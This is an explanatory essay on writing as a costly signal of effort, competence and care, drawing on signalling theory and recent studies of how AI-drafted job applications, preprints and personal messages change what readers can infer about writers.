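# Writing as a signal of effort, and mutual suspicion when any text might be machine written

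## How writing came to tell readers about the writer

A piece of writing is evidence about its writer as well as its subject. An employer who reads a careful application, or a friend who reads a careful apology, learns something from the trouble somebody took to write it. Economists call this a costly signal because it reveals a hidden quality by being easier, or more worthwhile, for people who have that quality. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a polished letter in seconds for almost nothing, and the reader usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. How much readers can still infer about an author, and how far readers and authors can trust each other when any text might be machine written, depends on how the signal worked when writing took more effort.

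Suppose a bookkeeper is applying to a small furniture importer. Instead of sending the standard letter she has sent to forty other firms, she spends an evening reading about this one, notices that it has just opened a warehouse abroad, and explains how she would handle the tax on goods that cross the border. The employer can infer from her letter that she understands the trade and can explain a problem in an orderly way, and that she wants this job enough to spend a whole evening on the application. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes the same two inferences from a cold e-mail to a company, which used to show both a specific interest in the firm and an ability to write intelligently about its industry.

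Competence and care often occur together, but a writer can have one without the other. A gifted candidate may quickly write a good letter to a firm she hardly wants to join, and an eager one may work hard on a bad letter. Writing also signals the two qualities through different mechanisms, and easy drafting weakens each signal differently.

### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of how people show competence in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, an employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. The employer can observe some fixed attributes, such as age, and others that applicants can change at a cost. Spence used the word "signal" only for the changeable ones. His main example was education, whose costs included time and mental strain as well as money.

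The argument is easiest to follow with a letter. Suppose that applicants are either able or less able, and that passing for able is worth B = 10 to anyone. The employer starts with a hunch that able people send tailored letters and the rest do not, and so treats everyone who sends one as able. Each applicant now compares 10 with the cost of writing. The able applicant knows the trade and writes the letter at a cost of 4, which leaves her 6 ahead. The less able applicant has to look up what the other already knows, and redraft several times, at a cost of 12. He would end up 2 behind, so he does not bother. Only able people send letters, the employer's hunch proves right, and nobody has a reason to change anything. The condition is

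cost to the able < B < cost to the less able.

This outcome is called separating because different types of sender behave differently, so the reader can tell them apart. Spence's own example has the same structure. His workers are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, so a less productive worker gains 1 by passing for a more productive one. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2. If the employer pays the higher wage to everyone who reaches a threshold *y**, less productive workers won't get that much education when *y** is above 1, and more productive workers will when *y** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts workers perfectly, even though education in this example teaches them nothing.

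If a machine writes the letter, sending it costs either applicant only 0.5. While the employer still believes that a letter marks an able applicant, each gains 9.5 by sending one, so both do. The employer soon finds that senders vary in ability and begins to judge each of them as average. If half the applicants are able, a letter is then worth 5 instead of 10, which is still far more than 0.5, and an applicant who sent nothing would risk being judged less able. So everyone keeps sending letters, and the employer cannot use them to tell applicants apart. Economists call this pooling. Spence noticed that it can last because, as long as everyone sends a letter, the employer never sees evidence against the belief that people who don't are less able.

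A costly signal is informative only if its cost differs between senders. If the letter cost both applicants 4, both would send it, and if it cost both of them 12, neither would, so the employer would learn nothing in either case. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, gives the rule from evolutionary theory that a signal must cost fakers more than it costs the honest. Biologists have argued over the same point in animal communication. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue for trade-offs in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. The experiments with human participants in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested whether a cost on good senders alone is enough, or whether the trade-off has to differ with the sender's quality.

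Suppose a writing tool halves both costs, from 4 and 12 to 2 and 6. Both are now below 10, so the old letter no longer separates the applicants. The employer can restore the separation by looking for a letter twice as elaborate, which again costs 4 and 12. If the tool instead makes the two costs equal, asking for a more elaborate letter doesn't help, because every addition costs both applicants the same. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also say that a signal keeps some of its power when costs fall but still differ, and loses it when they become equal.

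Recent theory suggests that the effect of language models may fall anywhere between these cases. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes that assistance saves less able applicants more effort and so narrows the gap between them and the able. In that model, everyone may send the same kind of application. Alternatively, some of the less able may match the able while the rest reveal themselves by sending a basic application, or the able may still stand out, but only by producing much more. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, let workers buy output and submit it as their own. They find that signals can still fully separate workers by ability, but purchases by weaker workers raise the level that stronger workers must reach, so the ablest work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. These results come from models. Galdin and Silbert (2025),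 in *Making Talk Cheap*, used applications on the hiring site Freelancer.com to examine whether real job letters ever worked as Spence's theory requires.

### The same inequality for care

For care, the difference between senders lies in the benefit. Imagine two people who each owe a friend an apology. A proper one costs either of them 6, an evening spent going over what they did. The one who wants to keep the friendship values forgiveness at 10. The other mainly wants the awkwardness to stop and values it at 3. The condition for separation becomes

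benefit to the indifferent < cost < benefit to the one who cares,

and 3 < 6 < 10 satisfies it. Only the person who cares writes, and the friend can infer as much from receiving the letter. If the cost drops to 0.5, both benefits exceed it and both people send an apology. Neither of them has changed in how much they value the friendship, but the friend can no longer see it.

So a signal of care can work even if it costs everyone the same, as long as the cost is high enough. Charging everyone equally could in principle restore that signal, but it would do little to restore the signal of competence. If a charge of 6 were added to the machine-written job letter, the letter would cost each applicant 6.5, which is still below 10, so the able and the less able would both send it.

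The inference from effort to care was never very secure, though. In real life, people differ both in what they gain from writing and in what they give up to do it. A parent of small children, for whom a free evening is worth 15, may care a great deal and write nothing, while a fluent writer may produce a moving page in ten minutes. Strictly, the inequality shows only that the sender wants the result, which is also true of a swindler who values the relationship because he is after someone's savings.

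A good apology requires understanding as well as effort, which gave readers some protection. Wojtowicz and DeDeo start from four requirements that the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare set for an apology: identify who offended whom, acknowledge the incident in detail, recognise the harm, and affirm that the act broke a norm. Nobody could do this without understanding what happened and why it hurt. They compare it to a proof of knowledge in cryptography, where one party convinces another that it knows something by doing what would be nearly impossible without that knowledge. On their account an apology must show both effort and understanding, so a laboured letter that misunderstands the offence fails, as does an accurate one that looks offhand. The medium can also add evidence. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten note, which is a more credible sign of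 remorse than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake.

### When free words still inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send. The wording of such a message does not prove it sincere, but readers should not always ignore it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that can give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job if it is low. The firm can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability gives the firm no information, since she would make it either way.

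Most situations lie somewhere between these. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender then reports only a rough range, not an exact value, and that the report becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more similar. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every applicant wants the employer to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Exact claims would be unreliable, because everyone would add 0.1. Rough claims can still be honest. Suppose applicants can say only "beginner" or "experienced", and the employer takes "beginner" to mean an average ability of 0.15 and "experienced" to mean 0.65. An applicant at 0.2 would like the employer to believe 0.3. "Beginner" misses that by 0.15 and "experienced" by 0.35, so she tells the truth because the only exaggeration available is too large. The dividing line falls at 0.3, where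 an applicant wants the employer to believe 0.4 and both words are equally far off.

The bookkeeper's letter always contained some claims that took no effort to make. If she writes that she cannot start before September, the employer has good reason to believe her, whoever or whatever drafted the sentence, because she gains nothing by inventing it. The employer never had much reason to believe her claim to be conscientious. Easy drafting undermines the claims that used to come with their own evidence, such as "I have studied your business closely", followed by a page that only somebody who had done so could easily write.

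Free messages can also be informative when lying is risky. In the simulations in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, signals that cost nothing to send stay reliable if the victims of deception punish it harshly enough. Colleagues and old friends can punish each other for lying. Spence was interested in job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal has to keep it reliable instead.

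### How much a signal reveals

Real letters never sorted people as cleanly as the models do. Some able applicants could not be bothered, and some weak ones made the effort. The measure for such imperfect evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives its effect on a reader's belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

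Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suited to it, so the odds that any one applicant is suited are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 80% of the suited applicants and 20% of the unsuited ones send a tailored letter. The likelihood ratio of a tailored letter is then 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, since 16 suited and 16 unsuited people send one. Not sending a tailored letter is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, which lowers the odds to 1 to 16.

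Now suppose drafting takes almost no effort, and 95% of both suited and unsuited applicants send a tailored letter. The ratio is now 95/95 = 1. The employer receives 95 impressive letters, 19 of them from suited people, so the chance that any given sender is suited is 20%, the same as before reading any letters. An employer who hasn't noticed the change and still uses the old ratio of 4 will put that chance at 50%.

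Spence described hiring as a move from prior to posterior beliefs, which the employer repeats with each batch of new staff. Readers can update their beliefs in the same way after any test of a text, including a check by software that tries to detect machine writing. In that case, the prior odds that a machine wrote the text depend on how common machine-written texts are among those being tested.

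### What the old signal got wrong

A tailored letter directly showed only that the writer could produce one with a bearable amount of effort. How well that tracked the quality the reader cared about depended on the job, since ease of writing is close to the whole job for a copywriter but has little to do with welding. Spence pointed out that a signal can be easier to produce for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another, so the same signal may work for some jobs and not for others.

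The errors also favoured some applicants over others. In the earlier example, where B = 10, an accountant might be as able as the first applicant but have learned English as an adult. A polished letter takes her 11 units of effort, compared with 4 for the native speaker, so she sends a plain letter or none, and the employer judges her less able. Meanwhile, a weak candidate whose aunt works in recruitment gets a polished draft with little effort. Some evidence suggests that employers lost little when help of this kind spread. Vaccari cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance that did not generate text raised applicants' chances of being hired, with no sign that employers were less satisfied afterwards. This suggests that at least part of the penalty for an unaided letter was probably for clumsy English rather than poor work.

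University admissions offer the largest body of evidence on class. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, found that the content and style of application essays were more strongly related to family income than were scores on the SAT, the standardised test that critics often accuse of favouring the rich. *Essay content is strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, a version of the same study, describes 240,000 essays by 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Admissions officers could therefore hardly read an essay without also reading signs of the writer's background, though the correlation does not show that they rewarded the richer style. Paid help is one likely reason for it. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (2022) notes that poorer students seldom get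 the counselling and essay advice that privileged students routinely receive. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) links heavier use of language models in admission essays to penalties that differ between socioeconomic groups, so one cannot assume that a free writing tool evens things out.

Outright fakes are old as well. Zhu and Molnar mention the job candidate who asks a seasoned colleague to write the cover letter, the apology copied from a template, and the ghostwriter. Stanford Humanities Center's *When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble* observes that marketing departments had perfected a smooth, impersonal prose long before any machine could imitate it. But ghostwriters charge fees, colleagues do only so many favours, and templates are usually recognisable, so these fakes lowered the likelihood ratio of a good letter without bringing it to 1.

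Even an honest signal can waste effort. In the worked example, if half the applicants are able and nobody writes letters, the employer judges everyone as average and each applicant gets 5. With letters, the able get 10 but put in effort worth 4, which leaves them 6, and the less able get nothing. If the expected letter grows until it takes effort worth 6 for the able and 18 for the less able, the able are left with 4, and everyone is worse off than without letters. Spence reached the same result for two groups of equal size, though he added that this sum leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs.

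Despite all these faults, letters that took effort to write gave outsiders a chance to be noticed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a student in a developing country whose school system awards no credentials trusted abroad. A thoughtful e-mail to a busy professor could once prove both her ability and her motivation, and might lead to mentorship and training. A student from a well-known institution can show both in other ways, so she loses much less when the professor stops trusting thoughtful e-mails.

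## What cheap drafting did to the signal of competence

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post small jobs, such as repairing an online shop, and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. Nearly all the applicants are strangers to the employer, so the proposal serves as a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert used the site's click records to see how long applicants spent on each application, which employers cannot see. They compared applications from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

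### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on a job and the moment of applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade each proposal on nine questions, for a total score from 0 to 18. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as correct English and relevant experience. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points on the first five. On a small set of proposals also graded by people, the model's marks differed from a person's no more than two people's marks differed from each other.

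Before ChatGPT, employers favored proposals tailored to the job. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher (a measure of spread, here about three points) improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in price, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. A proposal's general qualities had no detectable effect. Employers had good reason to respond to signs of engagement with the job, because the same worker scored higher when she spent longer on a proposal, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert accounted for that time, the link between a proposal's score and a five-star finish shrank by 41%. So a good proposal was informative largely because it showed that its writer had made an effort.

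In April 2023 the site added a one-click tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it. The tool's proposals scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, scoring one standard deviation higher was worth only as much to a worker as cutting the price by $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating. Among proposals that came from the tool, those that workers spent longer on scored lower, a reversal of the earlier pattern. This may be because the tool's draft already follows the job description so closely that most edits lower its score.

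The proposals' scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points instead of 3.0. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, unlike in the simple pooling described in the first section, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

Some of the decline may have happened because employers received more proposals and read each one less carefully. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that the average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29, and that an employer may get about 60 of them within a few minutes. The $26 and $15 estimates count only applications that the employer probably looked at, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

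### A simulated market without letters

The best-known numbers from this research come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert wanted to know who gets hired when letters carry no information. They could not learn this from records after 2022, because language models may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. So they modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, using each worker's price and effort to infer her ability and her cost (the least she would accept for the job). Then they removed the letters, let workers compete on price and visible traits such as reputation, and computed whom employers would choose. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

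These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including Spence's assumption that able workers find it easier to produce a good signal. Nobody measured ability directly. The simulation also goes further than the real market did, since a good proposal was still worth $15 in 2024, and employers in the simulation have no new way to judge applicants, such as a trial task. It is best read as an estimate of how much the letters had previously helped employers identify able workers.

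In the simulation, employers ended up with weaker workers but gained slightly, by less than 1%, because average pay fell by 5%. An able programmer who charges $120 for work worth $180 leaves the employer $60 ahead, and so does a weaker one who charges $80 for work worth $140. Abler workers in the model tended to have somewhat higher costs, so once letters disappeared and price counted for more, weaker workers who charged less won more of the jobs. Workers as a group lost 4%, even though they no longer spent anything on writing. Able workers with high costs suffered most. Employers hired them 24% less often because they could no longer use letters to justify their higher prices.

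This result depends on all employers losing the signal together, which forces workers to compete on price. A single employer who could still pick out the able applicants would gain a good deal. The result also depends on the link between ability and cost. If the ablest workers had also been the cheapest, employers could have found them by price alone, and losing the letters would have done much less harm.

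### How employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same site in the months around the tool's launch. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap between the important words in a letter and those in the job post. The site launched the tool on 19 April 2023, but only for workers on its more expensive membership plans, so the researchers could compare how letters changed for workers with and without access. GPT-4, a much stronger model than the first ChatGPT, had come out a month earlier, and the comparison depends on its effects having settled by then.

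Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were the most generic gained most, as one would expect if the tool replaces skill instead of adding to it. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%. Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because it could disappear if workers with and without access had already been diverging slightly.

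The change in how employers read letters is much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers vanished. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters that came from the tool and by 36% for those that did not. Some of the people who wrote without the tool had probably used ChatGPT. But employers could not tell who had used what, so a worker who studied the job and wrote every word herself also got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and those who had not reduced it by a little over a quarter. In the terms of the first section, the experienced employers were quicker to stop relying on a likelihood ratio that no longer held.

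The time workers spent on their applications still mattered. Most people who used the tool sent its draft within a minute, but when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, her chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, from an average of 0.44%. She may have spent longer on jobs that suited her anyway, so the extra editing may not have caused the increase. Still, this fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that effort predicted five-star work nearly as well after ChatGPT as before. The effort put into an application is still informative about the worker, but employers can no longer judge it by how well the application is tailored to the job.

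Employers turned to past reviews instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, while the share of jobs filled, the share completed and the level of pay all stayed about the same. These stable totals are not directly comparable with the simulation, because totals can stay level while work moves from one group of people to another. Cui and colleagues also observed only the first five months, when letters had lost only about half their value. Reviews may also be a poor substitute for letters, since reputation and the other visible traits accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers in Galdin and Silbert's model.

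Reviews don't help newcomers, who have none. People who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of the applications for coding jobs before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. A good proposal had been one of the few things they could offer in place of a record. A school-leaver looking for a first job outside such sites is in the same position, but has no star ratings to work towards.

Conventional cover letters show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University study accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports two field experiments in which language models improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no extra invitations to interview. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which matter less to recruiters. But when recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters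 that people had written themselves, whereas employers on Freelancer.com came to value tailoring less in all letters. Applicants can benefit from recruiters' preference for human writing only if recruiters have some way of knowing who wrote the letter.

### When AI could make the signal sharper

All of this evidence concerns tools that help weak writers most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that, in theory, employers will judge applicants more accurately with AI than without it if AI improves the letters of skilled people sufficiently more than those of unskilled people.

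In the first section's example, writing costs the bookkeeper 4, the equally able accountant who learned English as an adult 11, and a less able applicant 12, while being taken for able is worth 10. Suppose that 100 people apply, of whom 40 are like the bookkeeper, 10 are like the accountant and 50 are less able. Without AI, only the 40 bookkeepers write. The employer rightly takes them for able but cannot tell the 10 accountants from the 50 less able applicants. An applicant who sends nothing therefore has a one in six chance of being able in the employer's eyes, which is worth about 1.7 to that applicant.

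A tool that corrects and polishes English but has to get its facts about customs and tax from the user saves the accountant a lot of effort and the others very little. The cost of writing falls to 3 for the bookkeeper, 5 for the accountant and 11 for the less able applicant. All 50 able people write and nobody else does, so the employer makes no mistakes. A tool that does everything and lowers each cost to 0.5 leads back to pooling, with all 100 people writing and a letter worth only 5. The table shows what each person would have left, after the cost of writing, if they wrote.

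| Applicant | No AI | AI that needs a knowledgeable user | AI that does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, native speaker | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Able, second language | 1.7 (sends nothing) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Less able | 1.7 (sends nothing) | 0 (sends nothing) | 4.5 |

Cowgill and colleagues state the condition more generally. In their model,

quality of the letter = effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck.

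The employer wants to know an applicant's expertise but sees only the sum of that expertise and the boost from AI. How much the employer can learn from a letter depends on the covariance between the two, which is positive if experts tend to get the bigger boost and negative if novices do. People also differ in how much AI helps them for reasons unrelated to their expertise, which makes letters harder to interpret, so the covariance has to be positive and large enough to outweigh those differences.

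Suppose that expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and that the boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the letter reveals half of the variation in expertise. With AI and a covariance of *c*, it reveals

(1 + *c*)² / (4 + 2*c*).

The share drops to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise (*c* = 0) and rises to two thirds if *c* is 1. The break-even point is a *c* of about 0.62, which means a correlation of 0.44 between expertise and boost. The letter could also become more informative if AI helped novices so much more than experts that a poor letter indicated expertise, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

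They then ran an experiment in 2023, asking 343 people to pitch themselves for jobs or to pitch business ideas, in one field where they had experience and in another where they had none, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing judged whether each writer was an expert, knowing which pitches had involved ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT increased the error in these judgements by 4–9%. The pitches got better, but the ratings of their quality also became more similar. The evaluators thought 45% of the writers were experts both with and without ChatGPT (the true share was half), but with ChatGPT they had more trouble telling which ones. For pitches written with ChatGPT, they also offered about $2 more, on top of roughly $37, for a more expensive check such as a background investigation.

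The covariance was slightly negative overall but clearly positive among writers from countries where English is not the main language. In this group, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, perhaps because the experts knew enough of their field's vocabulary to direct it and notice its mistakes. On one of two measures of accuracy, evaluators also judged these writers more accurately when the writers had used ChatGPT. Accuracy did not clearly improve on the other measure.

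This is the best evidence so far that AI can make a signal more informative, but it is fairly weak. The writers earned about $12 an hour on a research website and were not really looking for work. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin on *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode named after the paper, Cowgill accepted that the study was a proof of concept. The result also comes from the ChatGPT of 2023, which needed a lot of guidance. With each improvement in the models since then, an ordinary cover letter has depended less on the user's knowledge, which moves such letters towards the last column of the table.

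Cowgill suggested to Benzell and Fradkin that AI often seems to help weaker performers most because so many people already score close to the maximum on the usual tests. Someone whose letter is already excellent has little left to gain. On a harder task where even experts have room to improve, such as a long analysis of real data, an expert with AI might do much better than a novice with AI. This could keep some written work informative about competence, but only while the expert adds something that the model cannot supply by itself.

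### Polished prose in science

Outside hiring, editors and reviewers of scientific papers have long taken accomplished prose as a rough sign of careful research, reasoning that people who have spent years refining an idea can usually state it precisely. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is one, using 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before a journal has accepted them. They identified papers where a language model had probably helped by using a detector, software that judges from the words alone whether a machine wrote a text. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a journal or at a conference by June 2024.

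More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores in place of publication. The likelihood ratio for complex prose in an AI-assisted paper had dropped below 1, making it mild evidence of weak work. An editor who cannot tell the two kinds of paper apart can infer even less from complex prose, because its opposite associations in the two groups partly cancel out.

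The reversal does not prove that AI made anybody's research worse. The detector was run only on abstracts, and it almost certainly missed authors who had heavily reworked the model's text. The papers it caught therefore come disproportionately from people who changed the text little, and who may also have been less careful in their research. Some reviewers may have recognised the style and marked it down. Long words and sentences are also a crude measure of good writing, since many excellent papers are plain, although the pattern held for other measures such as promotional language. Whatever the cause, an editor who still treated elaborate prose as a mark of quality would have been misled by the AI-assisted papers.

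### The barrier that cheap drafting removes

The strongest case for easier drafting is that it helps people like the accountant in the table, whose English hides her ability. Fourie makes the same point about researchers in *Writing Is Not Thinking*. Writing in English takes more effort for people who learned it as a second language, and that extra effort has nothing to do with how good their evidence is. Judging competence by prose therefore sorts people partly by where they grew up, and second-language writers should gain most when drafting becomes easier.

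Scientists' output is consistent with this. After researchers began to use language models, they posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the field, than similar researchers who did not. The estimated increase was 43% to 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they cannot show that AI caused the increase, since people may take up a new tool just when they have several papers to finish. Fourie notes that such studies count manuscripts and do not measure the quality of their arguments. He argues that a researcher who lets a language model make the first attempt to put a problem into words may end up with poorer judgement, even if the text is better.

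In hiring, weaker writers' letters have improved more clearly than their results. On Freelancer.com they gained most in tailoring, but the rise in callbacks is uncertain, and the Tilburg applicants got no more interviews. Correct English may not have been the main obstacle there, since Galdin and Silbert found that employers gave no detectable weight to the group of general qualities that included it. The most encouraging result still comes from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues with simpler writing help, described in the first section. However, Cowgill, speaking from memory to Benzell and Fradkin, cautioned that its data were too noisy to rule out a fall in the quality of hires.

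That tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, so it resembles the middle column of the table more than the last. It reduced the effort of writing correctly, which has little to do with ability at many jobs, but applicants still had to think of something relevant to say. A model that writes the whole letter removes both kinds of effort. The accountant has little reason to care which kind of tool people use, since she ends up with 5 in one case and 4.5 in the other, both far better than 1.7. The bookkeeper and the employer do have reason to care, but the employer cannot tell from a finished letter which kind of help the applicant used.

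How much of her gain the accountant keeps depends on what employers look at next. The 4.5 figure is based on the assumption that they treat all letter-writers as average. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reviews, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer rely on the prose will look at an author's reputation and university. Someone who writes in a second language is often also a newcomer. If the importer stops reading letters and asks for references from firms it knows, the accountant may be no better off than when writing was not worth it for her.

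## What cheap drafting did to the signal of care

A widow whose husband ran a hardware shop receives a condolence note from one of his customers. The note strikes the right tone and praises her husband's patience with people who didn't know the name of the part they needed. Weeks later, she learns that the customer typed a single line into a chatbot and sent what it wrote. The words are as apt as before, but she will probably value the note less because it no longer seems to show that the customer cared enough to spend part of an evening thinking about her husband.

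Kruger and colleagues found in 2004 that people judge work by the effort they believe went into it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) links this finding to the distrust of AI-written messages, and adds that customers value a service more when they can see the work behind it. Effort is a better guide to care than to quality. A slow plumber is not necessarily a good one, but the time the sender spent is a large part of what a condolence note offers.

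Zhu and Molnar take from Chaudhry and Wald three features that make a social signal look costly: it is hard to fake, the receiver can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something to send it. They argue that language models weaken all three. The sender now gives up perhaps a minute instead of an evening, and the recipient of a typed message cannot reliably check who composed it. Faking is also easier, though less so for some sentences than for others. A model can supply sympathy, but it cannot describe the afternoon a shopkeeper spent hunting for a discontinued hinge unless the sender types that in. Including a private memory therefore still shows that the sender remembers, but no longer shows that they spent much time on the letter.

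### Readers who suspect nothing

Zhu and Molnar tested whether people allow for the possibility that a machine wrote the messages they receive. In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine getting an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was a friend saying thank you, a nanny or a data analyst applying for a job, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, and the researchers lightly edited them. They told one group of participants nothing about how Alex had produced the email, a second that Alex had written every word alone, a third that Alex had generated it all with a chatbot and changed nothing, and a fourth that it could be either. Everybody rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. The table gives the average of these ratings, rescaled so that 0 is the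 average for all participants.

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about authorship | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The disclosure penalty is the drop in a reader's opinion of a writer once the reader learns the writer used AI. Here it is 1.33 points (the gap between the second and last rows), or 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If one participant were picked at random from each of those two groups, the one who believed Alex wrote the email would have the better opinion of Alex nearly nine times out of ten. But this is an extreme case, since Alex had not changed a word.

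More surprisingly, the first row shows that people who knew nothing about authorship judged Alex about as kindly as people whom the researchers had assured that Alex wrote every word. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce.

A reminder that the email might be machine written did produce some suspicion. To measure it, Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader averages the two certain impressions, weighting each by how likely it seems:

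impression when unsure = *p* × (impression if AI) + (1 − *p*) × (impression if human),

where *p* is the perceived chance that a chatbot wrote the message. With the table's figures, *p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or just under 20%. Readers may privately have put the chance higher and given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because it is worse to accuse a friend wrongly than to be a little naive.

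Zhu and Molnar consider even these readers too trusting, and point out that 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But a reader judging a message needs to know the share of messages written with a chatbot, not the share of people who use one. The average participant had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, about one day in six, and presumably not for every message on those days. A guess of just under 20% may therefore have been about right for late 2024, or even too high. The people who received no reminder were more clearly wrong, because they rated messages as if the chance were zero.

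*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 new participants. The messages were a social media post about an internship, a dating profile, and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. The pattern was the same as in the first experiment. Participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew a chatbot had written it gave lower estimates of all three, and the estimates of mental effort and accuracy accounted statistically for the whole penalty. This fits the idea that readers treat effort as a signal of care, but does not prove it, because people who already disliked the sender for using AI might have marked down everything else.

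Molnar reports in The Conversation that when nobody mentioned authorship, people tended to assume that a person had written the message. Heavy chatbot users were no quicker to suspect otherwise than light users or non-users.

### Whether suspicion has spread

Suspicion seems to depend heavily on the setting, and these results don't fit the claim that everybody now suspects everybody. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers, for whom watching for AI is now part of the job, may be in a bubble. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that some book reviewers have begun to use "AI-generated" as a criticism of prose they find generic. But Zhu and Molnar found no such habit in people reading a friend's thank-you email.

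Earlier experiments had concentrated on readers with some reason to be suspicious. In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by the hosts, and readers trusted a host less if they suspected that a machine had written the profile. The effect appeared only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and machine profiles. Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual*, reported that people who chatted using a tool that suggests replies used warmer language and liked each other more, but thought worse of anyone they suspected of using it. The tools in these experiments were primitive by present standards. Later studies have confirmed that suspicion harms the sender and found that it seldom arises unless something prompts it.

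*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. The researchers had two language models rewrite six posts from before 2020, then asked 214 people to rate a mixture of unlabelled originals and rewrites. The rewrites scored 0.02 higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which is no real difference. After the ratings, the researchers asked which posts AI had altered, and participants did little better than guess. When they gave a verdict on an original post, they called it human three times as often as AI-altered.

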